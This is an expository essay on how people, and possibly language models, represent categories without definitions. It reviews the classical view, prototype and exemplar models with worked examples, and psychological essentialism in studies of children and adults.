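# How People and Language Models Represent Categories Without Definitions

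## Categories, definitions and why definitions are not enough

A category is a set of things grouped together, such as all dogs, all chairs or all games. People constantly sort things into categories and mostly agree about the results. For most of the history of philosophy, the usual explanation was that people know definitions, such as the conditions that make something a dog. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) dates the first serious challenges to this idea to the 1950s in philosophy and the 1970s in psychology. The idea now has few supporters, and researchers have spent the decades since then looking for what people use instead of definitions. More recently, the same question has arisen about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which also use words like "dog" and "game" competently after training mainly on text.

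People can recognise dogs without relying on a definition. Someone who accepts the Great Dane and the chihuahua and rejects the fox might define a dog as "a furry animal with four legs that barks", but she will immediately agree that a hairless dog that has lost a leg and never barks is still a dog. A biologist could improve the definition by mentioning descent from wolves, but a four-year-old who has never heard of descent recognises dogs too. "Weed" is easier to define, as a plant growing where nobody wants it, but that definition still fits badly. A gardener who finds a stray tulip among the lettuces may want it gone without thinking it a weed.

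### Categories, concepts and kinds

The category of dogs consists of the dogs themselves. Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, describe a concept as a mental representation that picks out a category. Two different concepts can pick out the same category. For example, "triangular" and "trilateral" apply to exactly the same figures, although one concept concerns angles and the other concerns sides. So two people (or a person and a language model) could agree about which animals are dogs while representing dogs quite differently.

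People also use concepts to make inferences about the things they classify. In Medin and Rips's example, once you recognise a cylindrical object as a flashlight, you can infer that it has a switch and probably batteries, and that pressing the switch will produce a beam.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* describes the view that concepts are representations as the default in cognitive science. Looking for a concept inside a language model also makes the most sense on this view. Some philosophers instead hold that having the concept "cat" just is being able to tell cats from other things and to draw suitable inferences about them.

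Categories differ in what unites their members. Gold is a natural kind, a category thought to exist in nature regardless of what people call it, and a chemist who discovers something about one sample can expect it to be true of other samples. By contrast, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the category of round green things includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common. Chair is an artifact kind, a category of made things united more by a shared purpose than by a shared material. Some philosophers also count canoes and money as natural kinds because they support generalisations, but psychologists who compare the concepts often keep made things separate. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer uses the term "pseudo-natural kinds" for categories, usually of persons or social positions, that people represent as if they were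 natural kinds. "Shaman" is one wherever people believe that a real shaman differs inwardly from someone who merely performs the same rites.

### The classical view and its troubles

On the classical view, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership. The usual example is "bachelor", whose conditions are being unmarried, male and adult. In 1972 the linguist Jerrold Katz listed ten components for "chair", including "artifact", "portable", "something with legs" and "seat for one".

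The view that concepts are definitions lasted so long because it explained so much. On this view, a child learns a concept by putting together its defining conditions, and later applies it by checking them one at a time. The same conditions determine which things the concept refers to, regardless of what anyone thinks. They also explain why "Smith is a man" follows from "Smith is a bachelor" without further evidence. Any replacement has to explain all of this or show that some of it is wrong.

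Hardly any definitions held up. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, for example, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples. Laurence and Margolis retell a later one of the same type. Henry watches McEnroe beat Connors on television and concludes that McEnroe is this year's Wimbledon champion. But the cameras have failed, and the station is showing last year's final. Meanwhile, McEnroe is winning again on court. Henry's belief is true and justified, but few people would say he knows that McEnroe is this year's champion. Philosophers have since proposed many revised definitions but have agreed on none.

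Everyday words are also hard to define. In 1981 the philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to define the verb "to paint", taking the noun "paint" as given. "Cover with paint" fails because an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders without painting them. Requiring an agent doesn't exclude a man who kicks over a bucket of paint and ruins his shoes. Requiring an intention still wrongly includes Michelangelo, who intentionally covered the Sistine ceiling with paint but was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. Fodor then required that covering the surface be the painter's primary intention, but noticed that Michelangelo has this intention for the tip of his brush when he dips it in paint, and he doesn't seem to be painting the brush. Laurence and Margolis think the last cases may be weaker than they look, because "he painted his brush" could be true and merely an odd thing to say.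 Even defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is questionable, since the Pope is an unmarried man and people hesitate to call him a bachelor.

The best-known argument of this sort comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic games have in common, and tells the reader to "look and see whether there is anything common to all" (reproduced in the Topological Media Lab's *Aphorism 65-69*). Not all games involve competition, because patience (solitaire) is played alone. Not all involve winning and losing, because a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it is playing a game. He finds a network of overlapping similarities, like the resemblances within a family, in which any two members may share something but no single feature is common to all.

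Wittgenstein's counterexamples show only that the definitions he tried are wrong, and someone may still find a better one. But readers reject a definition because they already recognize patience as a game, so they must be using something other than that definition to recognize it.

Unclear cases are also a difficulty for the classical view. Shops sell carpets alongside sofas, yet people feel uneasy saying either that carpets are furniture or that they aren't. If the concept were a checklist, we would expect checking it to settle the matter. Defenders of the classical view reply that the items on the list can themselves be vague. "Black cat" clearly means a cat that is black, yet some cats are borderline black. That reply works for black cats, but applying it to carpets requires a definition of "furniture" that is vague in the right place, and nobody has one. I would therefore count unclear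 cases as a repeat of the first difficulty more than as a separate refutation.

Psychologists gave more weight to typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge a member to be. They did so because a checklist of requirements treats everything that meets it as an equally good example. Philosophers added Hilary Putnam's argument that people can think and talk about gold while being wrong about what makes it gold.

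### Looking for hidden definitions

A defender of definitions can still say that they exist but people can't state them. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, note that several philosophers have argued this, though they think the more likely reason for the long failure to find definitions is that there are none. The reply has some merit, since people speak grammatically without being able to write down the grammar. But a hidden definition that guides behaviour should leave some trace in it, and psychologists looked for that trace.

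In 1974, Walter Kintsch tested whether words with more complex definitions take more processing. Many theorists analyse "convince" as "cause to believe", which would make it more complex than "believe". Kintsch had people listen to sentences such as "The doctor was convinced only by his visitor's pallor" and "The story was believed only by the most gullible listeners", and respond as soon as they heard a particular speech sound. Earlier work had found that people respond more slowly just after a rare word, presumably because it takes more processing. Kintsch matched his words for frequency and varied their supposed complexity, but complexity made no difference to response times. This result counts against definitions but doesn't rule them out, because with practice the mind might handle a whole definition as one unit, or a concept might be linked to its defining conditions without calling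 them up on each use.

Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) tested definitions differently in *Against definitions*, which became the paper people cite for the rejection of definitions in cognitive science. Their test case was "kill", which supposedly means "cause to die". On that analysis, "John killed Mary" has a hidden structure like "John caused Mary to die". Mary is the object of John's verb on the surface, but in the hidden structure she is the subject of "die" and has no direct grammatical tie to John. "John hit Mary" has no hidden second clause. So people who unconsciously recover the definition should feel that "John" and "Mary" are less closely related in the killing sentence than in the hitting one.

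Fodor and colleagues therefore asked people to rate how closely related pairs of words in a sentence seemed, a method Willem Levelt had used in 1970. They first checked that such ratings pick up differences below the surface, and found that the ratings did differ between sentences like "All of the men left" and "None of the men left", or "John wanted an apple" and "John ate an apple". But they detected no difference between "kill" and "hit", and concluded that the hidden definition of "kill" was not psychologically real. Verbs like "kill" were supposed to be among the easiest words to define, so the result seemed to count against definitions in general.

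I don't think this evidence is very good. Pitt (1999), in *In defense of definitions*, objects that none of the sentences in the check differed because of a definition. The check therefore could not show that the ratings respond to definitions, and without that a null result has no clear meaning. Gergely and Bever (1986), in *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs*, had already raised a more serious problem. Using three techniques, they found that ratings of relatedness don't follow distance in grammatical structure at all. The ratings shift with other things, such as how concrete the two nouns are and how directly one party acts on the other. If that is right, the ratings could not have revealed a hidden definition even if there was one.

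A word's meaning can have parts that don't add up to a definition. In Pitt's example, everything blue is coloured, but there is no further condition you could add to "coloured" to get "blue". People have taken the arguments against definitions to rule out this kind of internal structure, but they don't, as Stringer (2012) points out. Pitt goes further and argues that meanings do have such structure, because it explains why "male father" sounds redundant. Someone who treats every word as an unanalysed unit has to accept that redundancy without explanation.

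The main reasons to doubt the classical view are that centuries of searching have turned up few definitions and that typicality needs explaining. Laboratory searches for hidden definitions add little to the case against it.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. For each token, the model stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long.

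These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, commonly dozens. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Before the first layer, the token "bat" has the same vector in "the cricketer picked up his bat" as in "out of the cave flew a bat". Later in the stack, the two activations differ because they include information from the preceding words.

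To predict the next token, the model compares the final activation at the last position, call it $h$, with a second set of vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. These are the unembedding vectors. The score of token $w$ is the dot product $u_w \cdot h$: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w \cdot h}}{\sum_v e^{u_v \cdot h}},$$

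where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token gets a high probability when its unembedding vector lines up well with the activation.

All the numbers that govern these steps start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program runs the model on existing text and checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "the terrier wagged its tail" and the model gave "tail" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.6. With a probability of 0.5, the penalty would be about 0.7. The program adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

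Next-token training does not require anyone to give the model a list of dogs or a test for being a dog. Whatever lets the model treat terriers and poodles alike must come from the prediction task.

### A system that has read the dictionary

A language model's training text includes dictionaries, encyclopedias and a good deal of philosophy, and the model can produce a respectable definition of "weed" on request. "Without a definition" therefore can't mean that its training text contained none, just as it can't mean that an adult who owns a dictionary has never seen one. The question is whether the model depends on the definition it can produce when it sorts things into categories.

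Most examples can't show whether a system applies a definition or has learned how people use the word. A single plumber of forty is a bachelor by both the definition and ordinary usage, so a correct answer about him fits either explanation. Cases where the two differ are more informative. A system that applied "unmarried man" would count the Pope as readily as the plumber, whereas one that had learned how people use the word would show something like their hesitation. The Pope is now a poor test item, though, because philosophers have written about this example so often that a model could have learned the standard reply. The gardener's tulip might work better. A good definition also doesn't guarantee good sorting, since models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

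Researchers can also inspect and change a model's internal representations, which Kintsch and Fodor could not do with their listeners. If a model's use of "bachelor" depends on a condition about marriage, then changing how the model represents a man's marital status should change whether it counts him as a bachelor. That result alone would not show that the model uses a definition, because marital status could be one strong clue among many. Pitt's complaint also applies to models, since failing to find a definition behind "game" is weak evidence that none exists until the same search has found one where there probably is one, such as behind "triangle".

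## Judging by similarity: prototypes and exemplars

People can also classify something by its resemblance to things they already know. Someone who knows robins and eagles can tell that a kestrel is a bird without a definition of "bird". The hairless, three-legged dog that never barks lacks several common dog features, but it has enough others to resemble dogs more than anything else. Similarity comes in degrees, which might explain why people find some members of a category more typical than others, and why they hesitate over carpets.

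Psychologists have developed two main versions of this idea. In prototype theories, people compare a new item with a summary of the features common in the category, while in exemplar theories they compare it with individual members they remember.

### Family resemblance and typicality

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, measured Wittgenstein's overlapping similarities in six everyday categories, using 20 members of each. Earlier raters had judged how well each item fitted their idea of the category, rating a chair as very typical furniture, for example, and a telephone as very atypical. Rosch and Mervis gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, such as "has legs" or "you drive it".

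Each attribute received one point for each of the category's 20 items that had it. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' points. For example, an item with three attributes that apply to 15, 8 and 1 of the 20 items would score 24, while an item whose three attributes apply to 3, 2 and 1 of them would score 6.

If items seem typical because they share a lot with the rest of their category, then ranking them by this score should give roughly the same order as ranking them by typicality. The two orders matched closely in all six categories. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical orders, and 0 would mean no relation.)

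| Category | Correlation between family resemblance and typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical members | Attributes common to the five least typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Four of the categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and the other two had none. For fruit it was "you eat it", which is also true of bread. But cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles and trains have 36 attributes in common, while horses, blimps, skates, wheelbarrows and elevators have two. Rosch and Mervis noticed that participants felt sure all the members of a category had a lot in common, even when they couldn't name an attribute without counterexamples. If people think of cars and trucks when they hear "vehicle",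 they are thinking of things that do have a lot in common, so a definition will seem possible.

Typicality also depends on what an item shares with other categories. Penguins don't fly or sing, and they swim expertly with wings that look like fins, so they resemble fish more than most birds do. Frequency alone doesn't explain typicality. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* notes that people may see rugs and tables equally often and still find tables much more typical as furniture. It also reports that people recognise typical members faster, learn them earlier, and tend to mention them first, saying "apples and lemons" more readily than "lemons and apples".

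Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings to test whether shared attributes make an item typical, which the correlations alone couldn't show. They controlled which letters each string shared with the others. When a string shared more letters with others in its category, people learned it more easily, identified it faster afterwards and rated it as a better example. Sharing letters with a competing category had the opposite effects. Since nobody had seen these categories before, the overlap itself probably made some strings more typical.

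These experiments describe how categories are structured, but not how people decide what belongs in them. Rosch and Mervis said explicitly that family resemblance was a principle of structure and not a model of mental processing. They also admitted that separate attributes like "has legs" might be "an analytic myth", because people may perceive an attribute differently depending on what accompanies it.

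### Changing one's mind about bookends

A penguin can be a poor example of a bird and still definitely be a bird. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested whether membership itself has clear limits. They had 30 Princeton students judge whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then repeat the judgments a few weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were.

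Both times, the students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed with one another about moderately typical items, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers. According to *5.2 Nature of Categories*, people changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time. The chapter also describes a 1979 experiment in which James Hampton found no gap in people's judgments between members and nonmembers of a category. For example, sinks only just counted as kitchen utensils, and sponges only just failed to.

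The changes of mind are more informative than the disagreements, because students who each had their own precise definition of furniture could disagree with one another, but each should give the same answer twice. Later experimenters found that people were generally about as inconsistent when given a definite purpose, such as applying tax rules or organising a department store's stock, as when given none. This is evidence against the idea that students change their answers because they use different definitions on different days, depending on what they think the question is for.

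### The prototype model

A prototype summarises a whole category. Smith and Medin (1981) explain that a summary of birds saves people from storing separate descriptions of robins, chickens and a pet canary. The summary need not match any particular bird, or even any bird that could exist.

*Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) sets out a version of prototype theory in which the prototype is a set of attributes, some of which matter more than others. People judge how similar an item is to the prototype by the number and weight of the attributes it has, and they accept the item if its similarity passes a threshold. Suppose someone's bird prototype gives 3 points for feathers, 2 for laying eggs, 2 for flying and 1 for singing, with a threshold of 4. A robin gets 8 points and a penguin gets 5, so both qualify, but the penguin is less typical. A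 bat gets 2 and doesn't qualify. No single attribute is necessary, not even feathers, because the other three add up to 5.

This model explains both typicality and borderline cases. An item's typicality reflects its similarity to the prototype, and people waver over items whose similarity is close to the threshold. If the weights or the threshold shift slightly from one occasion to the next, people will still call robins birds but may no longer call bookends furniture.

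The model also predicts that people will accept more typical items more often. Hampton tested this using 482 items in 17 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg's data. After he adjusted for differences between the lists of items, typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in how often people accepted an item. Some of this fit came from clear cases, such as whether a car is an animal. But among the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people accepted, the correlation between the predicted and actual rates was still 0.85.

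Thirty-six items departed markedly from the prediction. People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality ratings predicted, and accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. After collecting further judgments about the items, Hampton concluded that looking like a category member raises an item's typicality more than its acceptance, while an item's underlying nature affects acceptance more than typicality. Other exceptions arose because people gave low typicality ratings to unfamiliar things, and high ones to things merely associated with a category, such as orange juice with fruit.

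The threshold also helps explain a 1989 experiment by Lance Rips. Rips asked people to imagine a round object halfway in diameter between the largest quarter (the American 25-cent coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across several such pairs, 63% of choices put the object in the more variable category, here pizza, but 69% of similarity judgments favoured the less variable one, the quarter. So people often placed the object in the category they found less similar. Hampton replies that the two categories can have different thresholds. Something has to be very similar to a quarter to count as one, but it can be less similar to a pizza and still count, because people know from experience how much pizzas vary. The finding may also be fragile, since Smith and Sloman replicated it in 1994 only when people thought aloud as they classified.

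### The exemplar model

The exemplar model has no stored summary. In Robert Nosofsky's version, the generalized context model, each remembered item is a point in a space, and the distance between two points represents how different the items seem. The similarity between a new item $x$ and a remembered item $k$ at distance $d$ is

$$s(x,k) = e^{-c\,d}.$$

Similarity is 1 when the distance is zero, and it falls towards zero as the distance grows. The positive number $c$ controls how fast it falls, so when $c$ is large, only close neighbours make much difference. To get the probability that someone puts $x$ in category $A$, add up its similarities to the remembered members of $A$ and divide by its similarities to all the remembered items in the categories under consideration:

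$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a)}{\sum_{k} s(x,k)}.$$

Suppose an animal is at distances 1 and 2 from two known birds, and at distances 2 and 3 from two known fish. With $c = 1$, its summed similarity is $e^{-1} + e^{-2}$, or about 0.503, to the birds and $e^{-2} + e^{-3}$, or about 0.185, to the fish. The probability that someone calls it a bird is therefore $0.503 / (0.503 + 0.185)$, or about 0.73. With $c = 2$, the probability rises to about 0.88.

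A prototype model can give exactly the same answer here. Suppose the animals lie along a line, with the birds on one side of the newcomer and the fish on the other. The average bird is 1.5 away and the average fish is 2.5 away. Applying the same formula to those averages, with $c = 1$, again gives about 0.73. So a good prediction from one model is often no evidence against the other.

Distances in Nosofsky's model also depend on what people attend to. In the simplest version, the distance between two items is a weighted sum of their differences,

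$$d(x,k) = \sum_m w_m\,|x_m - k_m|,$$

where $x_m$ and $k_m$ are the items' positions on dimension $m$, such as size or shape, and $w_m$ is the share of attention that dimension gets. Imagine someone who knows one fish, a salmon, and one mammal, a cow, and now meets a dolphin. Say the dolphin differs from the salmon by 1 in shape and by 4 in how it breathes, and from the cow by 4 in shape and by 1 in how it breathes. If shape and breathing get equal attention, both distances are 2.5, and with $c = 1$ the dolphin is equally likely to count as a fish or a mammal. If breathing gets 80% of the attention, the distances become 3.4 to the salmon and 1.6 to the cow, and the probability of "mammal" rises to about 0.86.

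### Which model fits better

In many experiments, people learn to sort unfamiliar patterns into categories and then classify further patterns. They often classify the pattern at the centre of a category at least as accurately as the ones they studied, even though they never saw it in training. Psychologists often took this as evidence that people had formed a prototype, but the exemplar model predicts the same result, because the central pattern resembles many of the studied patterns at once, whereas a studied pattern may closely resemble only itself.

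Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, used a computer simulation to show how a summary of a category could arise without anyone storing it. In the simulation, every experience leaves its own trace in memory. A cue activates all the traces at once, more similar traces more strongly, and retrieves their combined content. People who remember only individual birds could therefore describe a typical bird.

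Nosofsky found more specific support for exemplars by using one task to predict others. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, people first learned to identify 16 stimuli individually. Nosofsky used their confusions to place the stimuli in a space, with the ones people mixed up close together. The exemplar model used that single arrangement to predict accurately how people sorted the same stimuli in four category tasks, but only when its attention weights could differ between tasks. Adjustable weights make the fit somewhat less impressive, because they give the model more ways to match the data. But the weights are not arbitrary, since people tend to learn to attend to whatever separates the categories.

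In another experiment, the prototype and exemplar models each correctly predict one of two results. Rips and Collins (1993) described groups whose members came in two clusters, such as a group made up of ten-year-old children and their fathers. Participants rated someone of average height as more typical of such a group, but thought someone as tall as a typical father or a typical child more likely to belong to it. Suppose that the children are all 140 cm tall and the fathers 180 cm, and count 10 cm as one unit of distance with $c = 1$. For a person of 160 cm, similarity to one child plus similarity to one father comes to about 0.27. For a person of 180 cm, it comes to about 1.02. The exemplar model therefore predicts that the taller person is more likely to be a member. A prototype at the average height of 160 cm predicts that the person of that height is more typical. Hampton points out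 that the participants had seen graphs of the heights, which may have encouraged them to think about frequencies.

Overall, the evidence favors exemplar models for categories that people learn one item at a time in a laboratory. But Wills explains in *Models of Categorization* that the formal models he reviews mainly concern adults sorting abstract visual shapes, where prior knowledge is unlikely to help much. People already know a great deal about everyday categories such as furniture and fish. Hampton's results with everyday categories fit the prototype model well, but they don't rule out exemplar models, because typicality might come from similarity to remembered members. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores that possibility. For everyday categories, the evidence that people judge by similarity is much stronger than the evidence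 that they compare items with either prototypes or exemplars in particular.

### Typicality with a definition

If typicality shows that a concept isn't a definition, concepts with definitions shouldn't have typicality effects. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this with "even number", "odd number", "female" and "plane geometry figure", alongside the more usual "fruit", "vegetable", "sport" and "vehicle".

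Armstrong and colleagues first repeated one of Rosch's rating experiments and found that people rated some even numbers as better examples than others, just as they did with fruit. In a second experiment, people were also faster to confirm that better examples belonged to a category, both for well-defined categories like "even number" and for everyday ones like "fruit". To check whether people believe that evenness comes in degrees, the researchers then asked new participants directly whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. These participants judged categories like "odd number" to be well defined, but still rated some members as better examples than others.

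Typicality effects therefore can't show that a concept lacks a definition. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept might have two parts, a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for quickly identifying likely members. Hampton also discusses the example of grandmothers. A grandmother is the mother of a parent, but a typical one has white hair and bakes cookies. People can use white hair as a clue without thinking that it makes someone a grandmother.

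A defender of the classical view could use this division to argue that "furniture" might have a hidden defining core too. But a precise core should produce steady answers about membership, and people keep changing their answers about bookends. The defender would have to say that the core is vague or that people often can't consult it. Armstrong and colleagues argued that lists of features, whether defining or merely typical, are too simple to describe mental categories in general, so they did not return to the classical view either.

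Hampton concedes that prototypes don't explain membership for concepts with definitions, such as "even number" or "grandmother", but maintains that they explain it for most everyday concepts, which have no such definitions. The concession seems right, and it weakens prototype theory only slightly. But it means that psychologists need judgments of membership as well as typicality ratings to test the theory, and so does anyone who finds typicality effects in a language model.

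### Which features count

Even where no definition is available, similarity has a more basic problem, which is that any two things are alike in countless ways. A sparrow and a teaspoon both weigh less than a piano, and both fit in a shoebox. A sparrow is more like an ostrich than like a teaspoon only if having feathers counts for more than fitting in a shoebox. In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity therefore can't explain categories unless something else determines which features count.

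Their answer was that people have theories, not necessarily scientific ones, about the things they classify. Anyone who believes that birds need wings to fly has connected two features that a plain list would leave separate. As Hampton describes their view, typicality may depend largely on similarity, but membership depends on how well something fits the causal explanation behind the category. He compares this to a doctor looking for the condition that best explains a patient's symptoms. On this view, people may see two things as similar because they already put them in the same category.

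Hampton answers that prototype theory has always based similarity only on the prototype's attributes, which can include an animal's parentage or internal organs as well as its appearance. He also doubts that most people's everyday concepts involve explanations as well developed as a doctor's.

That reply makes similarity precise enough to test, but it assumes that the list of attributes is already given. Rosch and Mervis got their lists from students, who presumably left out irrelevant facts, such as that a chair weighs less than a piano. Nosofsky's model allows attention to shift between dimensions as people learn a task, but the experimenter has already chosen stimuli that differ in only a few ways. In the dolphin example, the probability of "mammal" rose from 0.5 to 0.86 only because breathing got more attention than shape, and the formula doesn't explain why it should. For animals and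 plants, one possible explanation is that people believe a hidden essence causes the features they can see.

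## Belief in a hidden essence behind natural kinds

People used the word "gold" correctly for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Some of them also mistook pyrite, or fool's gold, for gold because it looks similar. In the 1970s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke explained both facts by arguing that a word like "gold" applies to whatever has the right hidden nature, even if nobody knows what that nature is. Psychologists then asked whether ordinary people believe in such hidden natures, and whether the belief affects how they classify things.

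### Elms and beeches

Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He knew little more than that both were common deciduous trees, so his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech. But by "elm" he still meant elms, and calling a beech an elm would have been a mistake. Nothing in his head explains why, because a definition, a prototype or a set of remembered trees that fits elms and beeches equally well can't pick out one of them.

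Part of Putnam's explanation was that speakers defer to experts. Someone who buys a gold ring means the same metal as the jeweller, though only the jeweller can test it. Samples also matter, because "water" applies to the liquid in the local rivers and lakes and to anything else of the same kind. People could use the word this way long before chemists discovered that the liquid was H2O. Kripke similarly argued that gold could turn out not to be yellow, if a trick of the light had misled everyone, and would still be gold.

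*Water is and is not H2O*, by Tobia, Newman and Knobe, retells Putnam's best-known example, Twin Earth. A liquid there looks and tastes exactly like water and quenches thirst just as well, but chemists find it is a completely different compound. The standard answer among philosophers is that the liquid isn't water.

This theory is about what words refer to, and it leaves open what speakers believe. "Water" could refer to H2O even if the speaker has never wondered what water is made of.

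### The essence placeholder

In *Psychological essentialism*, Medin and Ortony (1989) proposed that people act as if the members of many categories share an essence, a hidden property that makes them what they are. Few people could say what the essence of a tiger is. They have only a placeholder for it, a belief that some such property exists.

Suppose a child learns that tigers are a kind of animal. She assumes that every tiger has something inside, an essence, that makes it a tiger and causes the features she can observe, such as stripes and a roar. She can then reason from effect to cause and conclude that an animal with these features probably has the tiger essence. She can also reason from cause to effect. If she learns that one tiger has an unusual liver, she will expect other tigers to have the same kind, because the same essence shaped them all. Psychologists call this last inference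 category-based induction.

An essence may not always have its usual effects. According to *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts* (Ahn, Kalish and colleagues, 2001), Medin and Ortony had in mind animals like a tiger that is mute, albino or three-legged because of something that happened during its development. Someone who believes in a dog essence can likewise accept that a hairless, three-legged animal that never barks is a dog. The belief might also explain why some similarities count for more than others. Feathers matter because the essence of birds presumably causes them, whereas fitting in a shoebox has no particular connection with being a bird.

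The belief may be false. Gelman points out in *Childhood Essentialism* that the members of a species don't all share an identical inner property, and that species differ because of which populations interbreed. People could also hold only part of the belief. Rips (2001) distinguishes several parts in *Necessity and Natural Categories*, including that an essence makes something a member of its kind, that it causes the member's other features, that it lies within each individual, and that it is the same in all members.

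### When appearance and kind conflict

Since nobody can identify an essence, psychologists look for signs that people believe in one. They usually invent a case in which something looks like one kind of thing but is another.

In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) tested 20 Stanford students with sets of three pictures. One set showed a flamingo, a bat, and a blackbird that looked more like the bat. The students read that the flamingo's heart had only a right aortic arch and the bat's had only a left one, then said which the blackbird's heart had. Across 20 such sets, they based their answer on category rather than appearance 86% of the time. Other students had rated the lookalike pairs as much more similar than the same-category pairs (5.49 against 2.46 on a seven-point scale).

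Four-year-olds heard simpler facts. For example, the experimenter told them that a tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and a dolphin pops above the water to breathe. She then showed them a shark that looked like the dolphin, called it a fish, and asked how it breathes. Other children answered questions about similar sets of pictures under different conditions.

| What the children saw and heard | Answers that matched the category name |
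|---|---|
| The shark looks like the dolphin, and the experimenter calls it a fish | 68% |
| The shark looks like the dolphin, and the experimenter calls it a dolphin | 88% |
| The shark appears alone, with no facts about the other animals | 53% |
| The experimenter calls the shark a fish, but asks about a property such as weight | 49% |

The 53% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the children didn't already know the answers. Appearance sometimes misled some children, but none in the main group consistently relied on it, whereas 37% consistently relied on category.

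The children might have just matched the repeated word "fish". Gelman and Markman therefore tried different names for members of the same category, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", and the children still went by category 63% of the time. They also asked other children to choose a coloured dot for the third picture, which has nothing to do with what an animal is like. Those children followed the category in 57% of their choices, which was not reliably above chance. With only 16 children in each group, the gap between 63% and 57% is weak evidence. The question about weight is a better test, because the children heard the same repeated word but on average didn't use it to decide whether the shark weighed 20 pounds like the fish or 100 pounds like the dolphin.

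Adults also generalise some properties differently from others. Rips describes a 1994 experiment in which Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein asked people about bears, tunas and whales. People thought whales were more likely to share an unusual liver with bears than with tunas, but more likely to share a zigzag way of travelling with tunas. A single measure of similarity between the animals can't explain both answers, so people seem to think about what would cause each property.

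Researchers still disagree about whether young children go by category or by appearance. *Perceptual to category transition* describes studies that support each view and considers the conflict unresolved. Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. Gelman notes that when children sort things without help, they typically rely on features such as shape. In the shark experiment, a trusted adult had already told them what the animal was. The result is therefore better evidence of what children infer from an animal's category than of how they decide which category it belongs to.

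### Changing an animal

Frank Keil (1989) studied membership more directly by telling children stories about discoveries and operations. In one type of story, scientists find that an animal that looks like a horse has the insides, parents and offspring of a cow. In another, a doctor permanently alters a horse so that it has stripes and eats wild grasses like a zebra. Rips reports that between kindergarten and second grade (roughly ages five to eight), children increasingly judged the animals by their insides and parentage rather than their appearance. But even kindergartners did not think that a horse in a zebra costume had become a zebra, or that a porcupine could become a cactus.

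Older children accepted that someone could turn a coffee pot into a bird feeder by changing how it looked, but denied that the same sort of change could turn a horse into a zebra. They had never seen a doctor turn a horse into something like a zebra, so they couldn't have been remembering what people call the result. They apparently thought that something about the horse survives the operation, but that nothing comparable survives when a coffee pot is altered.

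In the 1989 work that included the quarter and pizza example, Rips also found that adults judge category membership differently from similarity. Some participants read about an animal that changed to resemble another kind, for example a reptile that came to resemble a fish, but could still have normal offspring of its original kind. They rated this animal as more similar to a fish but more likely to be a reptile. Other participants read about animals that look like one kind when young and another when mature. They rated the young animal as more similar to the first kind but more likely to belong to the second.

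Hampton's version of prototype theory could partly account for this, because it allows a prototype to include an animal's parentage or offspring. If having reptile offspring has enough weight, the changed animal still counts as a reptile. But then the animal should also seem more similar to a reptile, unless people weight features differently when they judge similarity. The theory would need to explain why the weights change, and belief in a hidden cause is one explanation.

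Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, asked three- to five-year-olds about insides and upbringing. Four- and five-year-olds usually said that a dog without its fur is still a dog, but that a dog without its blood and bones isn't. That answer doesn't require belief in an essence, because a dog without blood or bones would be dead. The questions about upbringing are more informative. Children typically said that a baby cow raised among pigs would still moo and have a straight tail as an adult. They also thought that a seed from an apple would grow into an apple tree even if planted in a flowerpot with flowers.

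### Do people need to believe in a single cause?

In 2000, the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that none of these findings requires belief in an essence. People need only believe causal laws of the form "something about being a tiger causes stripes". Someone who believes this will expect a new tiger to have stripes, and won't think that painting stripes on a lion makes it a tiger. She doesn't have to believe that the "something" is a single hidden property that all tigers share. She can accept that some tigers might have stripes because of their genes and others because of their diet, or that stripes and fierceness might have separate causes. Strevens explained the calf among pigs in the same way. The experimenter had told the children that it was a cow, and they believed that something about being a cow causes mooing.

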